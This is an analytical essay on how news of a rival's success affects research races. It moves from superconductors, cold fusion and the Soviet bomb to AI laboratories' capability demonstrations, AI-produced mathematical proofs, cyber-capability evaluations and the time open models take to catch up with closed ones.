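
A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when it is very cold. In 1973 a niobium compound superconducted at 23.2 K (kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero), a record high that stood for more than a decade. The magazine Physics Today later wrote that the search lost direction in the late 1970s, when researchers gave up trying to get higher temperatures from the same family of materials. In 1984 Paul Grant of IBM's Almaden laboratory in California closed a program on organic superconductors that had reached only about 10 K. Many people in the field had therefore become doubtful enough to quit, or nearly so.

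In January 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, of IBM's Zurich laboratory, saw signs of superconductivity at up to 35 K in an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. According to Physics Today's *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen*, written in the spring of 1987, Bednorz and Müller's paper did not start a rush when it appeared in September, although it included the recipe. Many leading researchers were preparing for a January conference on a different class of superconductors. Earlier reports of record temperatures had turned out to be measurement flukes, so a single paper was weak evidence.

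In December, groups from Tokyo and Houston presented confirming results at a meeting in Boston. By the end of the year, laboratories in Tokyo, New Jersey and Beijing had independently reached transition temperatures of up to 40 K by replacing the barium with strontium. According to Physics Today, everyone with experience in superconductivity then dropped everything to work on the oxides. The program for the American Physical Society's March meeting had closed before mid-December, and one of its 3,080 abstracts was about the new material. At the meeting, 51 speakers presented results in a special session that ran from 7:30 p.m. until after 3 a.m.

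This was a huge response to a rival's success, but those who responded had also learned the method. They could make the material by mixing a few powders, heating them and pressing them into pellets.

Rivals learned less from the next success. On 16 February 1987 the US National Science Foundation announced that a team from Alabama and Houston, led by Paul Chu, had seen superconductivity at up to 92 K. On the advice of a patent attorney, Chu kept the composition secret until the team's papers came out on 2 March. For two weeks, rivals knew that superconductivity at about 90 K was possible but not in which material, which makes this one of the closest examples in the history of science to a pure signal of feasibility.

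Time's *Superconductors!* (1987) reports that Chu's success made competitors more enthusiastic. Many thought they could guess the composition and went to work. Donald Ginsberg, a physicist at the University of Illinois, bought an air mattress and an alarm clock for the nights ahead. On 21 February, another Tokyo group announced a superconductor at around 90 K and also kept its composition secret.

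Researchers at Bellcore, the telephone companies' research laboratory, identified a 90 K superconductor only after learning which metals it contained. They had made samples of an oxide of yttrium, barium and copper on 3 January, but a magnetic test suggested that the material was very probably not a superconductor. They did not test it again after the announcement on 16 February that a 90 K superconductor existed. On 25 February the Chinese newspaper *People's Daily* named the three metals. The researchers measured the samples' resistance that day, seven weeks after making them, and found that two of the five became superconducting at 91 K.

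It is unclear how much harder people worked because of the February announcement. The specialists had already dropped their other work in December, so they could add little effort. The news was also less surprising than it would have been a year earlier. On 3 February the theorist Philip Anderson had told Physics Today that 100 K might be a realistic expectation. The announcement also raised the value of the prize, because 92 K is above nitrogen's boiling point, and liquid nitrogen is a far cheaper coolant than liquid helium.

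Dosis and Muthoo use superconductors as their example of a rival's success increasing effort. They date the rush to the New York meeting in March, but by then Chu's formula had been in print for more than two weeks and several laboratories had reached 90 K in a family of compounds. The events of December and late February are better evidence for their argument.

Losing the first race did the other laboratories little harm. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize in 1987, but others could still reach higher superconducting temperatures, identify crystal structures, make thin films and look for a theory. Chu himself began by confirming IBM's result, and within two months his team had surpassed it.

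The rush also drew in newcomers. Barth and Marx, in *Mapping High-Temperature Superconductors*, counted about 65,000 articles and patents on this family of copper oxides by March 2006, almost all from after 1985. Output peaked around 1989 and then fell by 70–80%. *Mapping ceramics research and its evolution* (2015) found that the number of authors per paper rose as ceramics researchers teamed up with physicists. Papers on superconductivity in 1988 averaged 3.5 pages, compared with five for all papers, which suggests their authors were in a hurry. These counts show that many people entered the field, but not whether they came because the problem was solvable, the method was easy or the prize was large.

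The 1987 rush partly repeated itself in January 1988, when *The New York Times* reported that Chu's group had reached 120 K in a compound containing bismuth. Physics Today described the resulting torrent of activity as somewhat similar to that of the year before, although this time most laboratories soon received preprints with the details. Keeping the details secret for two weeks in 1987 therefore doesn't seem to have slowed the rush much.

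### Cold fusion, 1989

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, in a small cell with a palladium electrode in heavy water. They claimed that the cell's heat output was four times the power they put in.

According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, laboratories around the world raced to reproduce the cold fusion result before they had seen the paper, and even high-school students tried. Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* (1989) reported that scores of research groups had tested the claim within two months, and that more rejected it than supported it. In November the US Department of Energy decided not to put more money into cold fusion.

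Cold fusion is a useful case because the claim was false. Nobody had a working recipe, so people must have worked on it because of what they hoped or believed. By contrast, some of the researchers who switched to superconducting oxides in 1987 did so because the recipe worked when they tried it.

But we can't infer from this effort how strongly the laboratories believed cold fusion would work. Suppose an attempt costs $50,000 and a success would be worth $10 million in patents and grants. The attempt is then worthwhile if a laboratory thinks its chance of success is above 0.5%. Cold fusion was cheap to attempt and would have been worth far more than $10 million, so we would expect many sceptics to try it. Many of the groups also wanted to check Fleischmann and Pons's claim rather than compete with them.

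The 1987 rush to study high-temperature superconductors and the 1989 rush to study cold fusion looked much alike in their first weeks. They diverged because several laboratories confirmed superconductivity at 90 K within days of learning the material's composition, while most laboratories that tried cold fusion found nothing. An announcement can set off a burst of work before anyone knows whether it is true, but the work lasts only if others can repeat the result.

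Hussain presents cold fusion as a research race that models that treat feasibility as certain can't explain, because effort rose, then fell, then settled at a low level as a few believers carried on. The fall fits Hussain's model, in which effort is proportional to belief. The rise is harder to fit because it followed an announcement, and firms in the model never hear announcements. Hussain, writing in about 2005, also thought the believers' persistence seemed to have been rewarded, but two decades later they still have no demonstration that other physicists accept.

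### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet government learned that an atomic bomb was feasible first from spies and then from the bombing of Hiroshima. The historian David Holloway describes this sequence in an interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

In July 1941 a committee of British physicists reported that an atomic bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and would take two or three years to make. A Soviet agent got the report to Moscow by October, but the Soviet government did nothing with it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, distrusted the report. A KGB officer quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book on the subject, said Beria thought the enemy was trying to lure the Soviet Union into spending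 heavily on work that had no future.

Stalin approved a small atomic research project in September 1942, and it grew slowly. Early in 1945 it employed about 1,000 people at most, by Holloway's estimate, and in May its leaders asked for only 400 more at the main laboratory. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. On 20 August Stalin signed a decree that turned the project into a crash program. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

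A demonstration may convince people when a report does not. A document that an enemy might have planted is nearly as likely to exist if the bomb is impossible as if it is possible, so by the odds form of Bayes' rule it should barely change a suspicious reader's belief. The destruction of a city is stronger evidence because nobody can fake it.

In late 1942, Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet bomb project, read a British report that spies had obtained and concluded that the bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. He could check the reasoning himself, but he didn't control the budget. Beria couldn't check it, and even after the war he asked his scientists how he could be sure that the metal they showed him was plutonium.

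Several other things also changed in August 1945, and any of them could have produced the crash program.

The war was ending, so the government had people and money to spare. The bomb's military and political value had also become obvious. The explosion was more destructive than Soviet leaders had expected, and Stalin feared that the United States would use its monopoly to shape the postwar settlement. Three Soviet memoirs describe Stalin saying at the Potsdam conference in July, after President Truman hinted at a powerful new weapon, that the Soviet project would have to speed up. If the memoirs are right, Stalin was already reacting to the stakes before Hiroshima.

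The Soviet Union also had help with the method. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for it at Los Alamos, gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy. On 12 August, between Hiroshima and Stalin's decree, the US government released an official account of the basic science, which the public could buy for 35 cents, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011). Carnegie Quarterly reports that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so stolen know-how may have saved it two or three years.

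The Soviet Union also didn't face much of a lost-prize effect, because the second country to build a bomb still has a bomb, as in Wiener's example. The case shows that a government can ignore evidence of feasibility for years and then respond to a demonstration within two weeks, but not how much of that response was due to learning that the bomb worked.

A smaller episode comes closer to isolating the effect of learning that a rival has succeeded. German physicists who had worked on their own country's project heard about Hiroshima on the BBC while the British were holding them in a country house and secretly recording their conversations. Holloway recounts that Werner Heisenberg dismissed the six o'clock news, supposing that some dilettante had fooled the Americans, but that the physicists accepted it after the nine o'clock bulletin. Heisenberg had had years to calculate how much uranium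 a bomb needed, but he had been very unclear about the amount. About a week after the news, he gave the others a lecture showing that the answer was kilograms rather than tons. He did the calculation properly only once he knew that a bomb had been built. He had no laboratory and no prize to win, though by then the newspapers had printed some technical clues.

### Catching up without learning about feasibility

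A firm may speed up after falling behind without having learned anything about feasibility. Two models explain this behavior in other ways.

In Doraszelski's race, the follower works harder because the leader can rely on its accumulated knowledge. In the model, when a rival's knowledge grows, a firm that already knows a lot spends more, and a firm that knows little spends less. If the rival is close to finishing, the race will soon be over, so a firm with a real chance of winning can afford to spend heavily for a short time.

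*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) offers an alternative to Choi's account of sudden waves of research after a quiet period, based on when firms choose to start. Two firms are considering research on the same patent, whose value rises and falls unpredictably. Starting is irreversible, so each has reason to wait and see whether the patent becomes more valuable. Once one firm starts, however, the other may lose the patent by waiting, so it may start immediately. Knowing this, both may hold back, like distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody breaks away.

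In one of Weeds's numerical examples, expressed here in millions of dollars, research costs $1 million to start and $0.4 million a year to continue, and succeeds at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year. A lone firm would break even if the patent were worth $3.25 million, but it does better to wait until the value reaches $8.1 million. Two firms wait until it reaches $10.6 million. If one started when the patent was worth between $6.5 million and $10.6 million, the other would follow at once. Both firms know from the beginning that the research can succeed, so the second would learn nothing about feasibility from the first.

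These explanations predict different things about when rivals speed up and which of them do so.

| Explanation | When rivals speed up | Which rivals speed up most |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility signal | On news of a success | Those who doubted, including some who had quit |
| Know-how spillover | On learning the method | Those able to copy it |
| Larger prize | When the prize's value becomes clear | Potentially all, including those sure of feasibility |
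| Accumulated knowledge | Gradually, without any particular news | Those who already know a lot |
| Lost value of delay | When a rival starts work | Those who were waiting to start |

The superconductor rush fits the first two rows best. It began after other groups had confirmed IBM's result, not when Müller and Bednorz started work. Accumulated knowledge can't explain why researchers abandoned the materials they knew. Allen Goldman of the University of Minnesota, for example, told Physics Today that his group had spent almost a year making thin films of other superconductors and now had to start again with the oxides. Accumulated knowledge may help explain why Chu caught up so quickly, since he had already been studying another superconducting oxide.

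The Soviet case is also poor evidence for the Weeds account. Moscow knew for years that Britain and the United States were working on a bomb before it seriously pursued one itself, although the war and Beria's suspicions could account for the delay.

The race to sequence the human genome fits Weeds's reasoning better. After Celera Genomics entered in 1998, the public Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and greatly increased its pace in 1999. Celera had not yet sequenced the human genome, so its success couldn't have triggered the change. The public project was already under way, but with Celera in the race it could no longer keep to a leisurely schedule.

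### Evidence from larger samples

Individual cases can't reliably separate these explanations, because each success reveals several things at once. Larger samples could, but most studies weren't designed to do so.

In a study of catching up that Doraszelski cites, Josh Lerner found that disk-drive makers trailing the leader in the 1970s and 1980s were the most likely to improve their products. The 1980s models predicted the opposite. The trailing firms may have learned from the leader's drive that a denser disk was possible, taken the drive apart to see how it worked, or had more to gain from an improvement, and the finding is compatible with each explanation.

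In drug research, Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson compared major companies' spending program by program. Once they allowed for events that affected all the companies, such as a new scientific opportunity, the companies' investments were only weakly related. This fits poorly with any theory in which firms react strongly to one another's moves, including Choi's. A company's research was also more productive when its rivals were getting good results. This suggests that companies learn from each other, but it doesn't show whether they learn that something can be done or how to do it.

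Krieger's study of abandoned drug projects has the best design so far. Companies using the same technology against the same disease had the most to gain when a rival gave up, yet they were the most likely to quit. In that setting, what they learned about feasibility outweighed the benefit of having less competition.

The same comparison would work for successes:

- A company using the same technology for a different disease receives the feasibility signal and loses no prize.
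- A company using a different technology for the same disease loses part of the prize and learns little about its own route.
- A company that shares both the technology and the disease with the successful rival is in the position of Choi's laggard.

If the first kind of company speeds up and the second slows down, the third kind's response would show which effect is stronger. The comparison would still need to exclude companies that had learned the rival's method, perhaps by covering only the months before the details became public.

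In laboratory experiments, unlike historical races, the experimenter controls exactly what players learn. So far these experiments offer little evidence that a rival's success encourages players by showing that the goal is achievable, since most of those who fell behind in the contests run by Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare gave up. Students playing for small sums over an hour may not behave like companies, but they face the simple trade-off in Choi's model without outside information or prizes such as the Nobel.

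Outside AI, there is good evidence that news that something is feasible brings in people who had doubted it or given up, at least where starting takes few resources and much of the reward is still available. The evidence is much weaker for a laggard in a winner-take-all race. No field study described here measures such a laggard's belief and effort before and after a rival's success, so the models' break-even belief, 68% in the $50 million race, remains a theoretical result.

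## What AI capability demonstrations tell rival laboratories

AI developers can rarely tell in advance whether a training method, or a given amount of computing, will produce a particular ability. They have to train a model to find out, which may cost millions of dollars. An ability is feasible if some method and amount of computing that a laboratory could use would produce it. When a rival demonstrates a model with that ability, other laboratories learn, without paying for the experiment themselves, that it is feasible.

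A demonstration in AI is less conclusive than a success in Choi's race, though. A rival's model shows only that the rival's own combination of method, data and chips was enough. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips is like the laggard described earlier, which was unsure of its own route. Feasibility in AI also changes with time. In Choi's race, the first stage is permanently either possible or impossible, but chips get cheaper and published methods improve, so an ability that nobody could produce last year may be within several laboratories' reach this year. If two of them produce it a few weeks apart, the second may have learned nothing from the first.

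A capability demonstration is public evidence that an AI system can do something nobody knew such a system could do. It usually reveals more than the fact of success. A paper may describe the method. Rivals can learn from a product whether customers want it, and they can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. A score or a proof from an unreleased model reveals the least.

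### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but over a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 175 billion in all. The main doubt had been whether size alone would bring new abilities, and GPT-3 could do tasks such as translation after seeing a few examples in its instructions.

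Ben Cottier, in a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, traced how models like GPT-3 spread. DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. Meta released OPT-175B, a successful replication of GPT-3, after 23 months. The GPT-3 paper had described the model's size, design and data, so rivals knew that such a model could be built and much of how to build it.

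By Cottier's estimates, Meta's project took a core team of 11 people 78 days, compared with 25 people and 92 days for GPT-3. The computing for the final training run cost about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3. On that estimate of 78 days, almost nine-tenths of the 23 months had passed before Meta began. Laboratories already knew that such a model was possible, so the delay must mostly reflect something else, such as the cost of computing or the lack of a reason to release a copy. EleutherAI, a group building open models, paid nothing for the computing behind its GPT-NeoX-20B, because the cloud company CoreWeave wanted somebody to test its hardware.

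DeepMind published its Gopher paper in December 2021, a year after training the model. Cottier thinks that this delay and an earlier one in publishing GPT-3 probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly. The reason for GPT-3 is mostly about news, since the model had so much impact once people heard of it, while the reason for Gopher is the know-how its paper provided about training large models.

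OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave rivals little new evidence of what was technically possible. Google had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, and OpenAI already sold developers access to models much like the one behind ChatGPT. The surprise was how many people used ChatGPT, perhaps 100 million within about two months. Google announced its own public chatbot, Bard, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. It could move that fast because it already had LaMDA, and it built Bard on a small version of that model.

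The one real doubt about feasibility was whether a company could release such a system to the public without having to withdraw it. Earlier in the month ChatGPT was released, Meta had taken down the demo of its science model Galactica after three days. But showing that a public release could last was a minor part of what ChatGPT revealed. Having a similar model also did not give a rival a similar business. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a 2026 commentary, describes OpenAI's leadership as mostly unchallenged for three years, until Anthropic pulled ahead in late 2025.

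### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

The most cited case of a feasibility signal in AI began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

OpenAI said it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets a reward for doing well. It also published graphs showing that scores rose with more of this training. It did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid o1's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

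The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a limited preview of a model similar to o1 in November 2024, according to VentureBeat. It released the full model, R1, with a technical paper on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1. Google and the Chinese company Alibaba had shown their own reasoning models in the meantime, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi k1.5 in the same week as R1. Both R1 and Kimi k1.5 used the approach o1 had pioneered, according to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*.

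A former OpenAI researcher told WIRED that DeepSeek had benefited from knowing that reinforcement learning works on language models. This is plausible, but DeepSeek already had some evidence of its own. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, it published a paper showing that reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems from about 47% to 52%. It later used the same algorithm for R1, and a version trained with reinforcement learning alone improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 olympiad qualifying exam.

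DeepSeek therefore already knew that the method could help a little, and learned from o1 that it could help enormously if a laboratory did enough of it. Its uncertainty was closer to that in Keller and Rady's model, where firms doubt how hard a problem is, than to that in Choi's, where they doubt whether it is solvable at all. Good news about difficulty usually changes a firm's expectations less than good news about solvability.

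But rivals also learned from o1 where to look, which matters a great deal when a laboratory has a limited number of chips. Suppose ten research directions look equally promising, only one works, and each takes three months to test. A laboratory testing them one at a time in random order needs 16.5 months on average to find the one that works. If a rival reveals which it is, the laboratory needs three months. Learning that reinforcement learning works therefore gives rivals more than evidence of feasibility, because it identifies the method, though it leaves out most of the details needed to reproduce the result.

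DeepSeek still had to find the rest of the method. Its paper describes failed attempts to train a second model to grade each step of the reasoning and to search through possible steps as game-playing programs do. Outsiders trying to guess how o1 worked had suggested both approaches.

The competing explanation for R1's quick arrival is distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek was quick partly because it extracted know-how from a rival's product. When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper later that year, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning that OpenAI's models had written, but conceded that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which would contain text written by AI.

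Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* identifies R1's major innovation as an automated form of trial and error. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, a referee of the R1 paper, couldn't rule out copying, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that copying wasn't needed to explain R1.

In one of the first replications, which came within days, researchers at Berkeley used reinforcement learning to teach a small model a number game for about $30, and the model began checking and revising its own attempts. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answer. The replications weaken the distillation explanation by showing that the method works without a supply of o1's reasoning, but they can't establish what DeepSeek actually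 did. They also provide little evidence about the feasibility signal, because the replicators had read DeepSeek's description of its method.

DeepSeek seems to have learned from o1 how much to spend on a method it already had. Nobody knows how much sooner this produced R1. Other laboratories followed within months, which is some evidence that the news of o1 mattered, but they may all have been working on reinforcement learning anyway.

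### Scores from unreleased models

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which would have earned a gold medal. It said little about the method, so rivals had little to copy. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score, which the olympiad's coordinators had confirmed.

Google DeepMind announced its gold-medal result two days after its rival, which is too short a time to train such a model. The announcements came close together because the contest had taken place that week. Google DeepMind had also reached the silver standard a year earlier with different systems, so a gold medal was the obvious next step. In this case, the laboratory learned from the first announcement only that a rival had reached the same level.

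Other groups took longer. On 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which reached a gold-medal score on the same problems. DeepSeek had taken almost exactly as long to follow o1. The similarity has little significance, because by November Google had sold access to a version of its model and laboratories had published a good deal about training models to write proofs.

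In the days after the contest, MathArena, a group that tests models on new competition problems, found that Google's publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31%, below a bronze medal. Within days, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that the same model had solved five of the six problems when made to repeatedly check and correct its own work. Their first version also gave it hints on two problems, such as trying induction, but they later got the solutions without hints.

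So the model already had the ability, but bringing it out took more effort than the first testers had used. Huang and Yang probably started their work before OpenAI's announcement, since their paper came out so soon after it. But their result shows how a demonstration could help a rival even without new training. A laboratory that knows AI can solve a problem has a reason to run its existing model on it for longer.

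In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture was that this number grows barely faster than n. The mathematician Noga Alon said it was surprising that the conjecture was wrong.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, then tried the problem on Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which also solved it, sometimes with OpenAI's argument and sometimes with a different one. Apparently it could have solved the problem earlier if somebody had asked.

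OpenAI's result revealed both which question to ask and which answer to look for. A solver trying to prove a false conjecture will never succeed, however able. Klein and Rady's drug companies are in a similar position, since only one has the right hypothesis, but AI laboratories can switch freely between trying to prove a conjecture and trying to disprove it. Alpöge's test has no control group, because there is no record of how often the same model failed on the problem before the news. OpenAI had also published its proof by the time of the test, so the result would be easier to interpret if Claude had no access to that proof.

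### Rumours and the Navier–Stokes equations

Rivals may also react to successes that nobody has announced. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof that their solutions always stay smooth or that they can break down. In early September 2026, false rumours spread that an Anthropic model had solved the problem. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that a system of up to 10,000 cooperating AI agents had solved it by proving that solutions can "blow up", meaning that quantities such as velocity grow without limit.

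Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* that the rumours had a real source. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been using models from both companies to extend an approach pioneered by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. After most of a year of slow progress, they began advancing quickly in mid-August. Buckmaster said their solution to one part of the problem was almost identical to OpenAI's and questioned how OpenAI had arrived at it. Mills reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that OpenAI denies any ties to their research.

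Outsiders can't tell how OpenAI reached the approach, because three possible explanations would all leave the same evidence, two similar solutions in the same week. OpenAI may have reached it on its own, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was public and an obvious place to begin. A rumour that a rival had succeeded might have persuaded it to put more agents on the problem. Or it might have learned some detail of the method, which is what the dispute is about.

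A rumour can also be nearly worthless. Over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026, people speculated that Anthropic had found a quick way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the world's encryption. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's actual result was an attack on a little-used encryption method that would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. A rival that had moved computing power to factoring because of the rumour would have wasted it.

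### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The result implies that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large table of numbers, although quick methods exist for the closely related determinant. OpenAI published its own proof 3 hours and 47 minutes later, according to the repository times in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

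The gap is too short to be the time OpenAI took to respond to the news. OpenAI's proof came with 440,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and it is unlikely to have written that much in an afternoon. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs also set different minimums on the number of operations needed for a table of size n. Anthropic's minimum grows roughly as exp((log n)^(4/3)) and OpenAI's as exp((log n)^(5/4)), which is smaller. If OpenAI had copied Anthropic's proof, it would presumably have copied the stronger bound too.

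A coincidence is not very likely either. If two laboratories finish independently, a month apart on average, the chance that they finish within 3 hours and 47 minutes of each other is about 0.5%. The more natural explanation is that OpenAI already had a proof, or was very close to one, and published when it saw Anthropic's. In that case, the news affected the publication date but not the discovery.

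Both laboratories had a proof in the same month, probably because they train models of similar strength on much the same mathematical literature and are both working towards P versus NP. If one laboratory's models can solve a problem, the other's probably can too. The similarity of the techniques, which Aaronson noticed on a first reading, fits this account. A month earlier, their models had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. They did so simultaneously and independently, according to Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*.

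Experts rarely quantify how one result changes their belief about the next, but Aaronson said the proof raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. That moves the odds from 19 to 1 to 24 to 1, so he treated the proof as about 1.3 times as likely if P ≠ NP is true as if it is false. This is weak evidence that P ≠ NP is true, but rivals need to know whether AI can prove it soon, and Aaronson would not guess about that.

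When a laboratory publishes a whole proof, later proofs by others tell us even less about the feasibility signal, because those researchers know the method as well as the result. For example, OpenAI published a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers in October 2026, and Andreas Maier reported in November that outside researchers had re-proved it.

Published proofs can be hard to use. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October, and Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had understood any of them. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for years. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's argument bizarre and thought a more natural proof might still exist. For now, a researcher in that position has learned mainly that the conjecture is true.

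### Tests of hacking ability

Official tests of hacking ability come closer to a pure signal of feasibility, because the tester reports what the model did but not how the developer trained it. The results are also more credible than a company's account of its own product, so by Bayes' rule they should shift rivals' beliefs more.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network simulated by the UK AI Security Institute. In December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated network in every run they completed. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over that network.

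The April result showed every laboratory that a model could break into a network on its own, but OpenAI probably did not need the evidence. A model that is good at long programming tasks is likely to be good at hacking, and every leading laboratory was already trying to make its models better at programming. OpenAI's models could have reached the December result without any news from Anthropic.

Laboratories that publish their models' weights (the trained parameters, which anyone can then download and run) were only slightly behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had closed the gap, so it no longer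 made sense to argue about who should have access to Mythos. This goes a little too far, because a gap of four to seven months would still give defenders some time.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The table compares the cases in which a rival's later success has a clear date.

| Demonstration | What else rivals could use | Time until a rival matched it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | A paper describing the model | 7 months for a better model; 23 for a successful open replication |
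| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Chatbots they had already built | About 10 weeks until Google announced Bard |
| o1 (September 2024) | The name of the method, training graphs, access to the product | About 10 weeks for DeepSeek's preview; just over 4 months for R1 |
| Olympiad gold (July 2025) | A few remarks on the method; later, rivals' papers and products | 2 days for Google; just over 4 months for DeepSeek |
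| VP ≠ VNP (November 2026) | Probably nothing in time | Under 4 hours |

Overall comparisons show a similar acceleration in how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, open models caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after its release, and with GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release. The research group Epoch AI later estimated the average gap on its general capability index at three months, and has since estimated it at four months for the period from January 2026.

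In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI had estimated in October that the gap was six to seven months for hacking ability alone.

### Why a short gap proves little

Short gaps would appear even if laboratories never heard of each other's successes, so these figures do not by themselves show that laboratories learn what to attempt from rivals' demonstrations. Suppose an ability comes within reach of five laboratories at the same time, because chips have become cheap enough, and each then needs a random time averaging six months to produce it. On average, the second laboratory will succeed six weeks after the first. With only two laboratories, the average gap would be six months,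 so a field with more competitors has shorter gaps even if laboratories learn no more from each other.

Know-how also shortens the gap. A laboratory can read its rivals' papers, hire their staff and train on their products' answers. If copying answers matters a lot, open models should be slower to match abilities that companies restrict in their public products, such as hacking, because there are fewer answers to copy. The gap in hacking does seem to be longer than the general one. That would suggest the difference comes from know-how rather than the feasibility signal, because news of a success arrives just as fast in both cases. This is weak evidence, because the two estimates use different tests and open models may lag in hacking for other reasons.

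The measured gaps between rival releases also depend on when laboratories choose to publish, so they can be much longer or shorter than the gaps between discoveries. DeepMind waited a year to disclose Gopher, and OpenAI seems to have had its VP ≠ VNP proof ready before Anthropic published.

A gap can persist even when the feasibility signal is strong. Rivals hear of a demonstration on the day it happens but are still months behind, so something other than doubt must be delaying them. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could dominate in one area by training directly on feedback from their users, which an open competitor with few users can't do. Overall, it argues that the long-run race between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability.

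Better evidence would come from laboratories that were not already working on the ability. If a laboratory had abandoned a method, then returned to it within days of a rival's announcement and before any details were public, the feasibility signal would be the most likely reason. But laboratories seldom publish which methods they have abandoned. Of the cases above, o1 comes closest, though DeepSeek was already using the method.

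### Telling a solver that a solution exists

Wiener thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is about halfway to finding it. The best-known story supporting this is that of George Dantzig, who arrived late to a statistics class at Berkeley in 1939 and copied two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. He solved them and later learned that they were famous unproved theorems. The story is limited evidence, because students who mistook an open problem for homework and failed to solve it don't become known.

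Researchers can use AI models to test whether knowing that a problem has been solved helps in solving it, with controls that a historian studying physicists can't have. They could give a thousand copies of the same model a recently solved problem whose solution hasn't been published, telling half that a solution exists and half that the problem is open. The copies share no memory and can't communicate, so any difference in success beyond chance would come from what they were told.

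Some existing tests cover only the case where the solver knows a solution exists. Every olympiad problem has a solution that a clever teenager can find in a few hours, and contestants know this, so olympiad scores may overstate how a model would do on an equally difficult problem that nobody had solved. Similarly, a software company that publishes a security fix tells everyone that there was a hole and roughly where. A summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the open model GLM 5.3 used published Firefox fixes to build working attacks on six releases before users had received the repaired version. The fixes also supplied know-how, so this doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that a hole exists.

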